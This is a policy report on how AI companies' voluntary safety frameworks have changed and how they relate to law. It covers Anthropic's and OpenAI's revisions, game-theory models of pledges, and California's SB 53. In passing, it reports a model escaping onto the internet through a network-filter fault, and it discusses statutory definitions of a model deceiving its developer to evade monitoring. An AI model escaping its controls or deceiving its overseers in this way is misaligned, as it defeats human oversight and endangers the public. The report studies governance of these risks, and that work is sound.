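Anthropic's old policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Above it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of this strength. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced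 the threshold with one for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case at either level, though its regular reports may include some of the same material. It dropped the commitment just as it was becoming harder to show that the commitment didn't apply, though the timing doesn't establish a motive.

The current text, version 3.4 of July 2026, still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors and apply only to models above the new threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own protections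 are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of this requires a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In the policy, Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

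In exchange, Anthropic offers more information. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some it uses only internally. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high, but justifies going ahead largely on the ground that its own models add little, it must discuss its competitors' models and safeguards in the report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what Anthropic describes as public goals, not hard commitments, for future safeguards.

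Whether this is compatible with the Seoul commitments is debatable, and nobody has the authority to decide. Under commitment IV, companies promised not to deploy a model if they cannot keep its risk below their thresholds. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could report that the overall risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway. In Anthropic's defence, the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds by any relevant risk factor, and perhaps that includes how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The text also allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did at length.

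The critics disagree about how much was lost. Williams and Freund were mostly negative at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a company faces far more scrutiny for breaking a promise to pause than for publishing an uncomfortable report. They also worried that others would weaken their promises without being as transparent. On reflection they became more favourable, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of constraints to a promise it would not keep. They added that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation.

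The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and that some had concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In a follow-up, Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. The Future of Life Institute's July index also recommended that Anthropic reverse course on version 3.0.

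It can be true both that Anthropic was more candid about the change than it needed to be and that people who had relied on the old wording lost that assurance. The most important fact for whether voluntary rules can last is that the company that published the first framework concluded it could not promise the strongest safeguards on its own.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, strengthening some commitments and loosening others. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. The July version also narrows the research threshold. Anthropic would not consider it crossed if AI tools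 dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals and its first pause

OpenAI had added a similar exit clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first verify that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it adds little to the danger of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

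Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The conditions are demanding as written, and outsiders would at least learn from the public acknowledgement that OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI itself would decide whether the conditions held. In the same revision, OpenAI moved the risk that models might manipulate people's opinions from the framework to other company policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning.

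Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI had never paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Some work stopped for longer than two weeks. OpenAI later wrote that it had held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra, so the framework may not fully explain it.

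On the day it disclosed the pause, OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework it had just applied, because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the document dated back to 2023, so there was a good case for updating it. But OpenAI will now revise the thresholds with a clear idea of which of its own models would cross them.

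By November OpenAI had added new requirements. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. The company now also prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its standards. These practices are stricter than those OpenAI described in 2025. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

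### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. Its page *Frontier safety* lists four versions, from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. For version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of these levels and described in more detail how it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

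Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, so that a risk triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before it becomes critical. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Both changes suggest that competition does not always weaken frameworks, although Google DeepMind, too, can reverse them at any time.

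In February 2025, The Midas Project listed Meta and xAI among the companies that had fallen short. METR's December 2025 list included an update to xAI's framework but none to Meta's. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted both companies among those with fuller frameworks. Zhu found that developers often weaken old commitments while adding new ones, so a fuller framework is not necessarily stricter.

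Some of the new text appears in separate documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose. The companies may have separated the documents only to keep them organized, but doing so could limit what an adherence duty achieves. If the duty covers only the compliance document, a company can keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where a regulator may be unable to enforce them.

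### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework and how its wording has changed, but it is much harder to find out whether the company ran its tests properly, protected its model weights as promised or applied its thresholds honestly. For much the same reason, Bengio and colleagues could not establish how effective the frameworks are.

Some of the best evidence of breaches comes from a company's own admissions. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible. Its new policy relaxed two of the requirements it had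 not met, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replacing the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, since frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and nobody could yet measure the margin with confidence.

Something similar happened in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards and amended the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from many users getting past a model's restrictions, and much less from theft by a few employees. Outsiders can judge that argument by reading the amendment, but without access to the company's systems they cannot judge whether Anthropic would have met the original standard.

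Commitment VI requires companies to assign sufficient resources to safety. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. These conflicting accounts give outsiders little evidence for judging whether OpenAI assigned sufficient resources.

Both companies have begun to allow outside review, under rules they set themselves. Under its current policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model above the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to assess the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. When Anthropic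 introduced the rule in February 2026, none of its models met the first condition. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their findings. However, they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may act on the report before they respond.

OpenAI proposed something broader in September 2026. As the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), its principles for outside audits cover four areas:

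- whether evidence supports the company's safety cases, from training to release, and whether the company kept to the conditions it stated
- whether safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour work under realistic conditions
- whether the tests for dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour are sound
- what happened in critical incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in

Audits like these could answer many questions that the existing ratings leave open. They would not be tied to a particular release, so auditors could have more time than pre-launch tests usually allow. But OpenAI and the auditor would agree on the scope in advance, and the company could limit access to protect its intellectual property. In September, OpenAI was still discussing pilot projects with several outside organisations.

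## Why industry rules become law and why they may not

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it blamed competition from companies that had promised less. Competition gives a careful company a reason to weaken its own rules, but also a reason to ask the state to impose them on everyone.

One argument predicts that voluntary rules will harden into law:

- Careful firms bear costs that their rivals avoid.
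- These firms therefore come to want one rule for everyone.
- Legislators copy practices that already exist.
- An accident supplies the political will.

The other predicts that voluntary rules will take the place of law:

- Firms regulate themselves to forestall legislation.
- Their pledges satisfy legislators.
- Fast technical change favours flexible rules over statutes.
- If a law passes anyway, the leading firms shape it to fit what they already do.

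### Costs, rivals and accidents

Caution put the leading AI companies at some disadvantage in 2026. On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training got onto the internet through a fault in the company's network filters, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and resumed training eleven days later. It acknowledged in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the pause had hurt it competitively. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. Both companies benefit from appearing careful, however, and it's hard for an outsider to judge how much harm either delay did.

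Caution can also benefit a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that, as Anthropic's chief executive, he has asked recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If this "race to the top", as he calls it, were strong enough, a law would be unnecessary. But Amodei concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into both the race to the top and the race to build more capable AI, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practice is inadequate.

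Good evidence supports the claim that careful firms want a common rule. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. According to The Decoder's summary, their statement argued that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

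But a common rule need not be a law. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Brockman also signed OpenAI's November call for shared limits. These positions are compatible if the companies would rather agree on limits among themselves.

Aviation is the usual example of legislators copying existing practice. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes how airlines adopted safety standards through their industry associations and federal regulators later built on them. He adds that a widespread practice can acquire legal force without a new statute, because courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. But aviation's standards had decades to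 become law, and Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress moves far more slowly than AI.

Accidents can produce laws. Wildeford cites the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, which collapsed in 1911, killed 78 people and led directly to the state's first dam safety law. But he points out that relying on accidents has a weakness, because the worst AI accidents, unlike a dam failure, might not be local or leave a legislature to respond. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models was closer to a useful accident, because it was serious enough to alarm people and small enough to learn from.

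### How restraint can keep the law away

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how firms can prevent legislation. Consumers can get a law passed, but organising and lobbying take effort. If firms regulate themselves enough, a law is no longer worth that effort.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4. If firms voluntarily make improvements worth 7, a law would add only 3, so nobody campaigns. Consumers end up with 7 instead of the 6 a campaign would have left them, and firms avoid the law's remaining requirements. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* gives conditions under which some people gain from such an arrangement and nobody loses, after counting the costs of political influence. It also presents evidence that firms reduced their releases of toxic chemicals where the threat of regulation rose, as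 measured by membership in conservation groups.

The consumers in this example do well only if the improvements last. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment is unlikely to remove it after the campaign ends, but an AI company can easily rewrite its safety framework. The evidence on toxic releases also suggests that restraint depends on a continuing threat of regulation, so a pledge that removes the threat may also remove the company's reason for keeping the pledge.

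It is harder to test whether pledges satisfy legislators, because nobody can observe the law that would have passed without them. The Seoul commitments did not stop California from legislating the following year. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that the causation may be reversed, with governments using voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition has already ruled out stronger ones. If so, the White House accord of September 2026 could be a symptom of federal reluctance to legislate, and a law would be unlikely to follow if the accord failed.

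A company's conduct doesn't reveal its motive. Innes and Sam (2008) list several reasons why a firm might cut pollution voluntarily. It may want to discourage campaigns for stricter standards, or to encourage stricter standards that raise its rivals' costs. It may also hope that officials will inspect it less often. Lyon mentions a more innocent possibility, that pollution is a sign of inefficient production and cleaning up saves money. An AI company that publishes an ambitious framework could have any of these motives, and different people within it could have different ones.

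The argument for flexible rules gained some support on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A law that applies only above that threshold would miss some of the most capable models. But McCandlish did not conclude that the rules should remain voluntary. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, and McCandlish wants regulators to consider capabilities and the pace of AI-driven research as well. A legislature can also let an agency update the threshold, which would give the law much of the flexibility that people value in voluntary rules.

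### Chemicals, nuclear power and disinformation

Jennifer Nash found that trade associations acted as environmental regulators only in industries that the public saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. The American chemical industry's trade association began its voluntary programme, Responsible Care, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the programme to 1989. Members had to follow codes of management practice, but for more than a decade they faced neither outside certification nor penalties for poor performance.

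In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested the programme using 1987–1996 data on the toxic releases that US plants must report to the government. They found no evidence that joining made companies clean up faster, and members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

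Lenox later described three ways such a programme can fail. Poor performers may join to benefit from its reputation, members may reduce their efforts after joining, and non-members may benefit from the industry's improved reputation without doing any of the work. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified similar collective action problems in Responsible Care.

Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in other ways, which weakens the comparison. The industry's association told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the programme's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Lenox told the same newspaper that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

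Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, acknowledged that Responsible Care may have begun as an attempt to "head off an avalanche of regulation". If so, it only partly succeeded. Congress had already passed the law on reporting toxic releases in 1986, and in 1990 it ordered regulators to write rules on preventing chemical accidents. In 2006 it authorised a federal security programme for high-risk chemical plants, some years after the industry had adopted its own. Congress let the federal programme expire in July 2023, so a voluntary practice that becomes law can later stop being law.

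Peer inspection worked better in nuclear power. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The operators' chief executives and the insurer that the operators jointly own see the grades, but the public doesn't.

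American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88 percent in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. These figures measure reliability more directly than safety. Stricter federal regulation and changes of ownership also contributed to the improvement, so nobody can say how much of it was due to INPO.

INPO's influence had limits. Its criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had far more effect after the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the top executives left soon afterwards.

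Part of INPO's work later became law, but it took a statute and a lawsuit because the regulator had preferred to leave it voluntary. In 1985 the commission endorsed INPO's system for accrediting training programmes instead of writing its own rules. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had called for binding requirements. The commission issued a training rule in 1993, which operators could largely meet through the accredited programmes.

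AI companies resemble nuclear operators in that one company's accident could bring strict regulation on all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies and had little to lose by teaching one another, while Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers.

The EU made its code of practice on disinformation part of a legal regime more deliberately. Online platforms first signed the code in 2018. In 2020 the European Commission found that they applied it unevenly and that it lacked common indicators for measuring results. In 2022 the signatories agreed to a stronger version with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. By then the EU was adopting the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks and allows fines of up to 6 percent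 of worldwide turnover.

On 1 July 2025 the code became a code of conduct under that act. Platforms can still choose whether to sign and which commitments to accept, but the largest signatories must now have outside auditors check their compliance. The Commission can also use the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has done enough about disinformation.

Some companies reduced their promises before this happened. Twitter left the code in May 2023, and in January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube. An adherence duty could likewise lead AI companies to promise less. Twitter, now X, was still subject to the Digital Services Act after leaving the code, because the act created the obligation and the code shaped how platforms could comply with it.

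These three well-known cases give little support to the idea that a voluntary rule becomes law because it works. Congress legislated even though Responsible Care was weak, and the regulator tried to leave INPO's training scheme alone when INPO was fairly successful. Accidents and the public alarm that follows them seem to matter more, though the many less well-known industry codes that succeeded or died might suggest a different conclusion.

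### A race with punishable pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) uses a mathematical model to test a middle course, in which companies choose whether to make a pledge but face a penalty if they break it.

Two developers race towards a prize *B*. A safe developer pays a cost *c* in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it has a disaster and loses everything it gained. In each round the developers also share a smaller market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds, and a safe developer needs *W* rounds on average to finish. The average payoff per round is:

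| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | *B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2) |

Han and colleagues mostly set *B* at 10,000, *W* at 100, *b* at 4, *c* at 1 and *s* at 1.5. If the chance of disaster is 60 percent, two safe developers earn 51 each, which is more than the 31 or so that two unsafe ones each earn. But an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns about 61, and the rival earns 0.6. Each developer therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

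The dilemma exists only at intermediate levels of risk. The prize is so large that the smaller terms hardly matter. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 percent in this example. Caution spreads without enforcement only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent. Between these values, developers would collectively benefit from caution but gradually become reckless, because in the model they tend to copy whoever is earning more.

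Han and colleagues then let developers make a pledge before the race, which takes effect only if both agree. This gives five strategies:

- **AS-in** pledges and plays safe if the rival also pledges, but leaves punishment to others.
- **AS-out** makes no pledge and plays safe anyway.
- **AU-in** pledges and cheats.
- **AU-out** makes no pledge and plays unsafe.
- **PS** pledges, plays safe if the rival also pledges, and punishes a rival that cheats.

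A developer playing AS-in or PS takes risks if its rival refuses to pledge. The clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic relax their safeguards when competitors lack them follow a similar logic, which is a better justification than simple reluctance.

Punishment slows both the cheat and the developer that imposes it. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers and calculated how much time it would spend in each strategy. At low risk, developers that stayed out of the agreement and ignored safety (AU-out) prevailed. Developers that punished cheats (PS) took over in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and those that stayed out but followed safety rules (AS-out) took over at higher risk. Some cheats survived when punishing slowed the punisher too much relative to its effect on the cheat. Results were similar in a second version, in which an outside institution replaces PS and does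 the punishing.

The alternative was to punish every unsafe developer, whether or not it had pledged. When punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher, this made developers too cautious at low risk, where the model treats faster development as better for everyone. Voluntary pledges avoided this problem because developers who were open about taking risks could decline to pledge and avoid punishment.

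The result favours making developers keep their pledges over imposing a rule on all of them, but it depends on several assumptions. The biggest is that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. With *s* at 1.5, recklessness is the better collective outcome in the model even at a 30 percent chance of disaster, which is absurd if the disaster could kill many people outside the company. If outsiders can be harmed, it is much harder to defend letting developers stay out of the pledge.

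The model also assumes severe penalties. In its main example, punishment cuts a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer, whereas a $1 million fine would barely slow a frontier company. And developers in the model cannot rewrite a pledge after making it. The Seoul commitments neither impose severe penalties nor prevent companies from rewriting their pledges, so the model is no reason to expect the commitments to work as they stand.

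### The proposals for joint limits

In a statement on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Infobae reported that the stated aim was to avoid disadvantaging more cautious companies. In May 2023 they had already suggested an agreed annual cap on the most powerful AI and an international body like the one for nuclear energy.

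One possible measure for the new proposal is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days before the proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends it. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called pretraining loss, and lower is better. For OpenAI's models, this loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4 and then below 0.8, where strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies what developers must achieve before going beyond it.

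Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from a general capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

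| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He says a limit on the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track models' capabilities after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. He would add auditors inside the companies and a waiting period before a company uses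 a new model to build its successor.

Others shared some of these doubts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, concluded that a perplexity limit would be good but less good than other ways of slowing development. They noted that a company could probably build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity score would make it look weaker than it was. Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

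A better measure would not solve the problem of enforcement. OpenAI's proposal includes no number, deadline or arbiter and gives governments no role. In Han's model, it is a mutual pledge without punishment. Auditors inside the companies could detect a breach, but someone would still have to punish it.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may be restricting competition. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Six days later four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to limit improvements to their products. Companies would face less legal risk if a law required the limits than if they agreed to them privately.

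An agreement among American companies would also leave out their Chinese competitors, who Amodei estimates are six to twelve months behind. At a forum in Hong Kong, Chinese experts accepted controls on dangerous systems but rejected a general slowdown, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, said development comes first.

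### Regulatory capture

Amodei's November essay goes further than OpenAI's proposal by asking for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the essay's main elements: risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside the companies, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before proceeding. Several of these would be process duties, and the power to block a model would create a risk-limit duty.

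Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published on the conservative site Hot Air, argues that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors, and that the outside evaluators would come from a network of safety organisations with financial and personal ties to the company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

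This suspicion has some basis. If every company has to wait 90 days, the leader keeps its lead, and Amodei himself has argued that coordination would give companies more time without sacrificing commercial advantage. Han and colleagues point out that compliance also tends to be easier for large companies than for small ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges the suspicion, writing that Anthropic advocates regulation even when this brings accusations of hype or regulatory capture.

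Anthropic's best answer is that some of its proposals would burden it more than its competitors. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than other developers do, so lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations could bring more of its models under regulation. Outsiders can't check this because developers usually keep their training figures secret. But the lower threshold would at least cover models that the current one misses. The government could also use its blocking power against Anthropic's models.

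A rule can suit the company that proposes it and still reduce the risk. Any common rule that works will remove a disadvantage for careful companies, so they will support it. The objection that a rule serves its proposer is stronger when it concerns who runs the system. If Anthropic's friends evaluated Anthropic's models, even the strictest tests would deserve little trust. Under Amodei's plan, government agencies would test models themselves or license others to do so, and a legislature could bar evaluators with financial ties to a developer.

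Companies can also capture policy by preventing a law or keeping it weak. Leading the Future lobbies for rules the industry likes, and some critics told Fortune that OpenAI's policy proposals were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, replied to Amodei's essay that laws are better than blog posts.

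## US state laws that require safety frameworks

California became the first US state to make companies' safety frameworks a legal requirement when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. In the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. New York and Illinois have since passed their own versions.

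### How SB 53 works

The statute defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

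Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model therefore seems not to count, although OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards against that kind of misuse.

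A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, so it has both an adherence duty and a disclosure duty. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company decides what approach to take on each subject. For example, it must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the statute doesn't require it to hire any.

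A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and what else it did to follow its framework. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

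The ban on false statements makes these reports more useful. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large ones may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Wang and colleagues had to accept companies' own accounts as evidence when they scored the White House pledges. Such accounts are still the main evidence in California, but a large developer can now be fined for a false one.

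Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and can change them at any time. After a material change, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This addresses the unannounced revisions that Zhu documented, at least when the change is material. The statute doesn't define "material". It also doesn't require advance notice or approval, and a company may weaken its framework. But one of the ten subjects is how the company revisits and updates its framework. If a company writes there that its board must approve every change, it must follow that procedure too.

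Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Stolen weights and loss of control count as critical incidents only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

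California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in November 2026, but the break-in might not meet this definition. It caused no known injuries, so it would probably have to qualify as deception. OpenAI could dispute whether its models had deceived the company or had materially increased catastrophic risk.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine for failing to meet their reporting duties. The statute creates no inspectors, so the attorney general may depend on reports from employees who work on safety risks. The law protects these employees from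 retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation.

These duties took effect on 1 January 2026, the usual date for a California law signed the previous September, because the statute sets no special start date for them. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) gives the same date for most of the law's provisions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, puts the start in January 2027, but that is when the first annual reports by state agencies are due.

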